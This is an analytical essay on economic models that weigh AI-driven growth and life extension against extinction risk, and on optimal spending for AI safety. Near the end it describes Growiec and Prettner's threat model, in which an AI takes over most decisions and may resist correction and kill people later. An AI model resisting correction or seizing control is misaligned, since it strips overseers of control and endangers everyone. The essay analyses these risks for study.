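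At a yearly risk of 2 percent, people should not run the AI at all. The expected loss in the first year would be 2 percent of six years' consumption, or 12 percent of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10 percent benefit. This holds for any value of γ because Jones always sets v to 6 at today's consumption. The break-even risk is 10 percent divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

With log utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from using the AI for 40 years to never using it. Jones thinks any reasonable range of estimates includes both numbers. So even people who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a large enough gain cannot use this model to decide whether to run the AI unless they know the yearly risk quite precisely.

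The value of a year of life matters just as much. If a year of life is worth 11 years of consumption, as the US health department's figures imply, people should refuse even the AI with a 1 percent yearly risk, because the expected loss is 11 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10 percent. If it is worth 4.5 years, as Jones's 2025 numbers imply, the AI with a 2 percent yearly risk becomes acceptable at first, and with log utility people should run it for five years.

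Faster growth also raises the break-even yearly risk but, when utility has a ceiling, hardly changes the total risk worth taking once people have switched the AI on. Suppose AI brought 30 percent growth instead of 10, at the same yearly risk of 1 percent. With γ = 2, people should use it for 5 years instead of 4.5. Consumption would grow to more than four times today's level, but the total risk they should accept would rise only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

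The acceptable risk under this rule also differs between rich and poor people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is about 0.8 percent. Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might be more willing to gamble for this reason. He also said the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so more willing to gamble with everyone's lives.

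### One gamble for permanent growth

The yearly risk is hard to estimate, so Jones's second model leaves it out. Society makes a single choice between never using AI and deploying it permanently. If it deploys AI, everyone dies immediately with some probability, and otherwise consumption grows faster forever. The model gives the acceptable risk, δ*, which anyone can compare with their own estimate of that probability.

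Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. Jones also discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, so the total discount rate is 2 percent. The table shows the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth and for a "singularity," in which consumption becomes infinite at once. The 4.5 percent column applies Jones's formula to the midpoint of the growth range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable to expect.

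| γ | 4.5% growth | 10% growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 15% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When γ = 2, yearly welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, infinite wealth would raise welfare in every future year from 6 to 7. The largest risk that any economic gain could justify would therefore be 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent.

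But people would get richer without AI too. At 2 percent growth, consumption doubles every 35 years. The first doubling raises yearly welfare to 6.5, and the second raises it to 6.75. Averaged over the whole future, with later years counting for less, yearly welfare without AI is 6.5. Ordinary growth thus provides half of what infinite wealth could add, and the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls to 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent. With 10 percent growth, the average is 6.83, and the acceptable risk is 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9 percent.

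With γ = 3, the gain is even smaller. The ceiling is 6.5 and ordinary growth raises the average to 6.33, so infinite wealth adds only 0.17, which justifies a risk of 2.6 percent. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explains the intuition that people who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

Jones also told SIEPR that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity." This is a slight exaggeration for γ = 2, where 10 percent growth provides two-thirds of the benefit of infinite consumption. But Jones is right that higher growth forecasts soon stop mattering. If utility has a ceiling, someone who expects 30 percent growth should accept only slightly more risk than someone who expects 10 percent.

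At γ = 2, the AI researchers' median estimates of the risk, 5 and 10 percent, are both higher than 10 percent growth would justify. The 5 percent estimate is only slightly too high, but a 10 percent risk would be too high even for infinite consumption. At γ = 3, both estimates are far too high. Near log utility, 10 percent growth would easily justify either risk.

With log utility, people should refuse a yearly risk of 2 percent in the year-by-year model but accept a single risk of 35 percent in the other. These results are consistent because taking the yearly risk brings only one more year of 10 percent growth, while taking the single risk brings 10 percent growth forever, with no further danger. The higher figure therefore applies only if AI becomes safe once people have survived its arrival. If every later generation of AI brought its own chance of extinction, the year-by-year model would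 be the better guide.

### The case for a ceiling

The view that faster growth justifies only a small risk depends on γ being well above 1. Jones's main argument for such values is that log utility (γ = 1) has an unappealing implication. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption has infinite value, so people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to get it, even a 99.9 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones also notes that a large economic literature concentrates on values of γ above 1.

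This is a good reason to distrust log utility for extremely large gains. It is a weaker reason to distrust it for 10 percent growth, where log utility implies accepting a gamble that many people would find reckless but that is not absurd in the same way. It also does not show that γ is as high as 2. At γ = 1.5, utility still has a ceiling, but the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth is about 10.3 percent under Jones's formula. That is just above the higher of the two survey medians, so someone who accepts the ceiling could still favor deploying AI for economic growth alone.

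Another model shows the same contrast between log utility and utility with a ceiling, but with far lower acceptable risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare growth of 1.75 percent a year without AI with much faster growth under an AI that has taken over most decisions. If the AI's goals are wrong, everyone dies at once. For 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the acceptable risk is 45 percent with log utility, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5, and about one in 87,000 at γ = 2.

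These tiny numbers come from the way Growiec and Prettner set the value of life. Jones infers it from what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life at the minimum consumption needed to survive has zero welfare, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000. If Americans consume $56,000 a year, the minimum would be about $1.20 a year, far too low to live on.

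With a multiple this high, people today are already close to maximum utility and have almost nothing to gain from growth. At γ = 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, while evidence from wages suggests about 6. The model supports Jones's finding that log utility and bounded utility lead to very different decisions, but it gives no good reason to think the acceptable risk is below 1 percent.

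### Growth that would happen anyway

Jones's year-by-year model has no growth once people switch off the AI, which overstates the benefit of AI. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. He also spreads the risk over the years of use instead of putting it all at the beginning.

For an AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best length of use near log utility falls from 37 years to 15 if the alternative is safe growth of 2 percent instead of a stagnant economy. (The 37 differs from the 40 above because Houlden uses γ = 1.01.) With γ at 2 or 3, people should never switch the AI on. A 4 percent risk that was worth taking to escape stagnation is no longer worth taking.

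The benefit of AI is now only the growth it adds, which is 8 percent instead of 10. With log utility, people should therefore stop using AI when v reaches 8 instead of 10, and this change alone cuts the time they use it from 40 years to 20. Extinction would also destroy the growth that people would have enjoyed without AI, so they should stop earlier still. At γ = 2 and a discount rate of 4 percent, the highest yearly risk worth taking falls from about 1.7 percent to about 0.8 percent.

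Houlden finds that ordinary growth matters less when AI brings 30 percent annual growth. After a few years at that rate, people are so rich that another 2 percent a year adds little to their welfare.

Growth without AI may be lower than 2 percent, however. In his 2025 talk, Jones suggests that electricity, computers and the internet may only have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could be the latest invention to do so. Giving up AI would then mean slower growth than today's. If growth without AI were 1 percent instead of 2, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth at γ = 2 in Jones's one-gamble model would rise from 4.9 to 7.3 percent. This strengthens the case for AI but still leaves the acceptable risk below 10 percent.

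### Late benefits and early dangers

Jones chose 10 percent growth to give AI "the benefit of the doubt," and in the one-gamble model that growth begins immediately. His more recent work makes these assumptions look generous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the work AI cannot yet do, which he calls production's weak links, will limit growth until AI does the vast majority of it. In his talk of the same title, he calculates that even an infinite supply of software would make people only about 2 percent richer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), these bottlenecks are strong reasons to expect a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

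A delay like this greatly reduces the acceptable risk. Suppose society takes the gamble now, but growth stays at 2 percent for twenty years before rising to 10 percent. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9 to 2.3 percent at γ = 2, from 1.9 to 0.6 percent at γ = 3, and from 35 to 26 percent near log utility. It falls because people would wait two decades for the benefits, and because ordinary growth would by then have made them about 50 percent richer, so extra consumption would matter less to them.

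The dangers of AI could arrive before its benefits. Jones points out that damage to one weak link can disrupt everything that depends on it. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might do little for total growth, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab. If the danger arrived only when growth sped up, the acceptable risk would fall much less, because people would have twenty safe years first and could decide later.

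### What Jones leaves out

Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up." He uses them to show how the trade-off works, and told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. The one-gamble model avoids these made-up numbers, but anyone who uses it to make a decision still has to estimate the actual risk.

Jones also assumes that people can only accept or refuse the risk, though they could also reduce it by funding safety research. At γ = 2, an AI with a 6 percent risk of extinction is too dangerous to deploy for 10 percent growth, but if research cut the risk to 3 percent, deploying it would be worthwhile.

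Both models also leave out the option of waiting. The year-by-year model lets people choose when to stop but not when to start, and the one-gamble model lets them choose only between now and never. A risk below δ* therefore implies that deploying AI now is better than never deploying it, but deploying a safer version in five years could be better still. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his would apply then.

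## The view that longer lives justify a large risk

If utility has a ceiling, faster growth can add only a little to the welfare of each year. But AI might also lengthen people's lives. When Jones assumes that AI halves the yearly risk of dying, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from less than 5 percent to more than 25 percent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates that if AI stopped people from aging, deploying it could raise life expectancy even at a 96 percent risk of extinction.

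### Why extra years escape the ceiling

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth can raise a year's welfare only from 6 to 7. A second year at today's consumption adds another 6, because it includes everything that makes a year worth living, such as food and friendships.

A longer life is also easy to compare with a risk of extinction, because both change a person's chance of being alive. Jones calls them "in the same units." Suppose an AI carried a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction, but its medical discoveries cut ordinary mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Each person's total risk of dying would still be 1 percent a year, so people would get any extra income without a higher risk of dying.

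Jones adds longer lives to his one-gamble model by assuming that AI immediately cuts the mortality rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the acceptable risk.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
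| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, nearly all of the acceptable risk in the last two columns comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, Jones's formula would still give an acceptable risk of about 26 percent at γ = 2 and 25 percent at γ = 3. The choice between these two values of γ therefore makes little difference once AI lengthens lives.

The value of a year of life, v, also matters less when lives get longer. Raising v from 6 to 11 cuts the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 2.8 percent for growth alone, but only from 29 to 27 percent with longer lives. People are then risking years of life to gain more years, so the dollar value of a year makes little difference.

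Even a modest fall in mortality would greatly raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, cutting mortality from 1 to 0.9 percent a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 111 years and the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 9.7 percent. The last figure is almost as high as the larger of the two median estimates from the survey of AI researchers. Someone who thinks utility has a ceiling, and so would refuse a 9 percent risk for growth alone, should accept it if AI also brought this fall in mortality.

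### The comparison with risky surgery

Bostrom writes about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Critics often compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong, because people who refuse superintelligence are not safe either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

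Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. A sensible patient might accept a risk that would be mad for a healthy person. Bostrom argues that people, who are all going to die anyway, could likewise reasonably accept a large risk for a good chance of a much longer life. This assumes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, which needs separate evidence.

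In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom gets this number by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy at birth, about 73. With superintelligence, people would stop aging and keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. They would still die from causes such as accidents, but would live about 1,400 more years on average.

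If x is the probability that launching kills everyone at once, life expectancy rises when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. At a risk of 97 percent, a person would have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, slightly more than 40.

In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at high risk. He also considers a much smaller gain, in which people live 60 more years instead of 40, perhaps because aging itself proves hard to treat. The cutoff is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

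Bostrom's general formula also allows for better lives. It uses quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how good they are. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly mortality hazards without and with AI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year without and with it, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life with AI were twice as good as life today, the cutoff for 1,400 years would rise only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent, because it is already close to 100 percent. The cutoff for 60 years would double to 67 percent, and it would reach 93 percent if life were ten times as good.

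Higher incomes could not produce improvements that large if utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would only raise the cutoff for 60 years from 33 to 43 percent. Doubling the quality of life would mostly require things other than consumption, such as better health or happier relationships.

### One formula for both

Jones's 25 to 30 percent and Bostrom's 97 percent look like a deep disagreement, but a single formula gives both results. A life with a constant mortality hazard m, discounted at a yearly rate ρ (rho), is worth 1/(ρ + m) present years. If AI changes mortality and leaves the welfare of each year alone, the acceptable risk is

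δ* = 1 − (ρ + m₁) / (ρ + m₀)

Jones uses a discount rate of 1 percent and lets mortality fall from 1 to 0.5 percent. The formula gives 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, and faster growth accounts for the rest of his result. Bostrom's simplest model has no discounting, and mortality falls from 2.5 percent (1/40) to 0.07 percent (1/1,400), which gives 97 percent. His later models add discounting, and at his medium rate of 3 percent a year the formula gives only 44 percent.

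| Discount rate | Jones: 100 to 200 years | Bostrom: 40 to 60 years | Bostrom: 40 to 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 33% | 97% |
| 1% | 25% | 24% | 69% |
| 3% | 13% | 15% | 44% |
| 5% | 8% | 11% | 32% |

The limit on gains from consumption does not apply to extra years of life, but discounting limits their value too. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 present years, and a life that never ended would be worth 33.3. Immortality would therefore raise the acceptable risk only from 44 to 45 percent, so at this rate it matters little whether people could live for a thousand years or a million.

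The choice of discount rate is therefore crucial, and no experiment can settle it. The rate here measures pure time preference, which is how much less someone values a year of life simply because it comes later. Some people think this preference is irrational and would use a rate of zero. Others would give up a year of life in the 28th century for an extra year with their children now.

In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it if AI lengthens lives. Jones tries a discount rate that is slightly negative after allowing for births (−0.45 percent a year). With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent without longer lives, but rises from 30 to 91 percent with them. It rises because future generations would live longer too, and such a low rate gives their extra years great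 weight.

Part of this effect comes from holding the birth rate fixed, since lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a simpler example in which the number of births each year is fixed instead, and people live twice as long. Without discounting, the acceptable risk is then 50 percent.

These examples assume that lifespans would never increase without AI. That assumption is acceptable for the next few decades, but ordinary medical research might well lengthen lives over the next few centuries. If it does, people born in the distant future would gain little from a risk taken today, while extinction would prevent them from living at all. The 91 percent figure is therefore much less believable than the 25 percent one.

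### What a constant risk of death hides

The formula also assumes that people face the same risk of dying every year. Bostrom sets that risk at 2.5 percent, which implies about 200 million deaths in the next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives only about 62 million, because most deaths come in old age. The assumption matters a lot if future years are discounted, because the next few decades then count most, and people alive today are more likely to live through them than the formula implies. Without discounting, only the average number of years matters, so the assumption makes no difference.

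If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, then at a discount rate of 3 percent, the acceptable risk for a life expectancy of 1,400 years would fall from 44 to 28 percent.

The same calculation gives an acceptable risk of 78 percent for a person with exactly 8 years left and 10 percent for a child with 70 years left, so the old and the young could disagree widely about how much risk to take. Bostrom notes that people who are old or ill should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and healthy. However, everyone would have to take the same risk at the same time.

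### Would people bet their lives to live longer?

Without discounting, the formula implies that a person should be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them at once on tails. Bostrom concedes that few people would take this bet. People might refuse it even if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

One explanation is that extra years, like extra dollars, lose value as people get more of them. Ten more years may matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom allows for this with the same kind of utility function that Jones uses for consumption:

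u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here x is the total number of quality-adjusted years, after any discounting, and γ sets how fast additional years lose value. This γ is different from the one for consumption, and much lower. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value from health economics studies, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35. Because γ is below 1, the function has no upper limit.

With γ = 0.26, doubling the length of a life multiplies its value by 1.67 instead of 2, so the acceptable risk for doubling one's remaining years falls from 50 to 40 percent. A person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death. Many people who refuse the coin flip would probably refuse that as well.

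For Bostrom's larger gain, the correction lowers the acceptable risk only modestly. For 1,400 years, it falls from 97 to 93 percent without discounting, and from 44 to 35 percent with a 3 percent discount rate. In his own version of this model, Bostrom also assumes that life with AI is twice as good as life today, and the acceptable risk falls from 72 to 61 percent. He got broadly similar results with another function, in which extra years lose value faster in very long lives.

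Discounting could also explain why people refuse the coin flip. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, even someone with no aversion to risk should accept at most a 23 percent chance of death to go from 40 expected years to 80. Adding risk aversion of γ = 0.26 lowers this to 17 percent, which seems closer to how people behave but is still a large risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds. He guesses that most, if asked, would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question absurd.

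If he is right, the acceptable risk is far lower than Bostrom's. With a utility function of the same form and no discounting, a person who would take at most a 1 percent risk of death to double their remaining life should accept at most a 5 percent risk for 1,400 years of life. Someone who would take at most a 10 percent risk for a doubling should accept at most 42 percent.

Haggstrom offers no survey, and a quick reaction to a bizarre question is weak evidence of what people would want after thinking about it. Heart patients do accept surgery that might kill them. But the evidence for Bostrom's γ is also weak for life extensions this large, because nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. Researchers can ask people how much risk they would accept for five or ten more years, but estimating the acceptable risk for a thousand more requires extrapolating far beyond their answers.

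Some people value extra years even less than these calculations suggest. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little benefit. A 1,400-year life then loses most of its value, and an early launch mainly endangers young people who have not yet had their 70 years.

Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the problems that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health, all of which he assumes AI would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living even in poor health, but it cannot show whether they would want to live for centuries.

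### Is 97 percent an acceptable risk?

One reader of the forum version objected to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. The reader thought almost everyone would find such a plan abhorrent, and that Bostrom's gamble is worse because it could leave no survivors.

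Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent, if its assumptions hold, and that it would be highly misleading to say it shows such a risk to be acceptable. The model leaves out, for example, the falling value of extra years and how the gains and losses are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same.

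Bostrom says that his results do not support any particular policy on their own, partly because he counts only people who are already alive. His later models also let society wait for safer AI instead of choosing between launching it now and never launching it. He is right that the calculation cannot settle policy, but his paper is easy to read as a case for accepting large risks. The table that contains the 97 percent figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk," and he writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting." A reader who objects to 97 percent could also object to the 61 percent in the more cautious versions of the model, which is still a very high chance of killing everyone.

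Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients decide for themselves. A failed heart operation kills only the person who agreed to it, whereas a failed launch would also kill everyone who objected. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks AI developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered that analyzing the trade-off can inform the decision, whoever makes it. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but the calculation cannot show that a company or government may impose the risk on people who would refuse it.

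A surgery patient takes the risk and also gets the benefit. With AI, everyone would face the danger, but another reader pointed out that life extension might go only to the rich. At a 3 percent discount rate, the average person should accept a 44 percent risk if everyone gets 1,400 years. If nobody knew in advance who would get the treatment, the figure would be 28 percent if only half of humanity got it and about 7 percent if only a tenth did. People who knew they would never get the treatment would have no reason to accept any risk for it.

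## The view that safety should be bought before the gains are collected

People could spend money to lower the risk of extinction before they deploy AI, much as a heart patient facing a dangerous operation can first look for a better surgeon. The calculations so far treat that risk as fixed and weigh it against the gains from AI. To decide how much risk to accept, people would first need to know how much of it money can remove.

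If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, cutting every American's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion across a population of 340 million. Even a cut of one in 3.4 million would be worth $1 billion.

### Jones's rule for safety spending

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that people will develop AI whatever happens. They divide their income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as they spend more. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a total discounted welfare of V. They choose x to maximize

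u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

Spending one more dollar on safety costs them u′(c), the welfare that dollar would have added as consumption. It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), and each bit of probability removed saves the same fraction of V. People should keep spending until the cost of the last dollar equals its benefit:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

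x / c = η × δ × V / (u′(c) × c)

The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of that spending (η), times the risk, times the value of remaining life. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

Jones starts with cautious numbers. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that 1 percent more spending lowers it by 0.01 percent of its level, so η is 0.01. The product, 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, is 1.8 percent. Jones reads this as 1.8 percent of GDP because he treats all income as consumption when there is no safety spending.

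### From the rule to 15.8 percent of GDP

Jones also models spending that becomes less effective as it grows, as it would in practice. In his baseline, the extinction risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. A full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, cutting the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, according to his slides. With γ = 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

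| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

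More effective spending can lower the best amount, because people need less of it to remove most of the removable risk.

Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the simulations.

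The best amount was zero so often because the first dollar on Jones's curve removes the most risk, so if that dollar is not worth spending, no later dollar is either. The first dollar is not worth spending when the risk is tiny or when little of it can be removed at a reasonable cost. In the baseline, Jones estimates that the first dollar brings benefits of about three times its cost, so making safety spending a fifth as effective would bring the best amount down to zero. More than 98 percent of the simulations gave either zero or at least 1 percent of GDP.

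The one-third figure depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is useless. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, only 12.8 percent of the simulations gave zero spending, and the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

### The cost of ten years of spending

These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes about a third of a 1 percent risk. But Jones values removing the whole 1 percent risk at only 1.2 years of GDP (valuing remaining life at 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger comes). A third of that is 0.4 years of GDP, so the policy would cost about four times what it is worth.

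The formula appears to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The last column of this table includes the cost of all ten years and keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions.

| Risk of extinction | Best yearly spending by Jones's formula | Counting all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
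| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this correction, safety spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent, and the best spending would be zero in roughly five in six of Jones's original simulations. But large spending is still justified for anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 or 10 percent. The best spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk, the same as Jones found for risks a tenth as large.

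The cautious calculation needs the same correction. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1 percent risk and $10 million gives $1,000 per person for the whole period, or $100 a year for ten years. For the United States that is $34 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of GDP. The result is positive even though the corrected baseline gives zero, because fixing η at 0.01 makes the first dollars spent extremely effective, while on Jones's curve they are hardly more effective than the ones that follow.

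### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Jones's baseline gives no weight to people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also leaves them out, for a political reason. Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction because extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that many voters reject this premise, and that governments acting on it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule cuts in risk. They argue that cost-benefit analysis, already a standard tool of government, supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments spend now.

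Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Because a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, an American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is about 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

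At $10 million per life, eliminating that 1 percent risk is again worth $34 trillion to Americans. A $34 billion program would therefore pass the test if it removed a thousandth of the risk, taking it from 1 percent to 0.999 percent. Governments could also buy some of this protection without solving any deep scientific problem. Shulman and Thornley's examples include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and safer laboratories.

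Their case is stronger for pandemics than for AI, because pandemics have happened before and laboratories know how to make vaccines. They call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Ord's 10 percent refers to any permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could include outcomes where most people survive. Treating all of that risk as deaths overstates what the value of a statistical life can justify.

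### What people paid to avoid Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones also compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. He suggests that spending a similar amount to reduce the risk from AI could be worthwhile if that risk is at least as large.

The comparison shows that a rich country will bear a large cost when its people are frightened of dying, but it is a poor guide to how much the country should spend. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was optimal. The 0.3 percent also counts the people who died despite the precautions, whereas the benefit of the precautions was the deaths they prevented. However, one difference favors spending more on AI safety, because extinction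 would kill everyone, while Covid-19 mostly killed people with fewer years left to live than average.

People who stayed home during the pandemic also protected themselves first. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) notes that no country could keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself, so she looks at spending on asteroid defense instead. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on it since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that this spending halved the danger, which lowered the average American's risk of death over ten years by about 12 in a million. On these figures, the country spent about $0.75 million for each American life it could expect to save, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses for people ten years from now.

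This low figure does not prove that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do this work. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and so puts little pressure on the government to spend more. That problem could be worse for AI, because nobody can calculate its path the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's.

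Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* offers climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it, even though climate trends are more predictable than trends in AI and the possible disasters are more concrete. Climate policy is therefore a precedent for spending around 1 percent of GDP on a long-term danger, but not for spending 8 or 16 percent every year for a decade.

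### Accepting a risk and still paying to remove it

Growiec and Prettner report two results that can look contradictory. With log utility, they find a 45 percent risk of extinction acceptable in exchange for 30 percent growth. Under the same assumptions, a benevolent planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk.

A planner who expects AI to bring 30 percent growth has reason to gamble on it, but also has more to lose if everyone dies before the gains arrive. A person could therefore agree with Jones or Bostrom that a large risk is acceptable and still want to spend heavily on reducing it.

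Growiec and Prettner estimate the risk in four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, they may still go wrong later in an AI that resists correction, with probability p₄. The total risk is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

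If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. Nobody has asked experts to estimate each one separately, so the paper's values are only illustrations.

The second step creates a dilemma that Jones's model lacks. Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions would limit growth, so the economy can grow fastest only if people hand those decisions to AI.

If the takeover goes badly, people may not die at once, and they would enjoy the faster growth until they did. An AI with no concern for people might kill them immediately, but one with an incomplete idea of human welfare might do so only after it found a way to stop supplying something they need, such as fresh water. Extinction could also come later if pollution and other side effects of rapid growth built up, or if the AI stopped working after people had come to depend on it. The planner with log utility would choose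 AI even if extinction were certain, as long as it was at least 42 years away. At γ = 1.5, it would have to be at least 196 years away.

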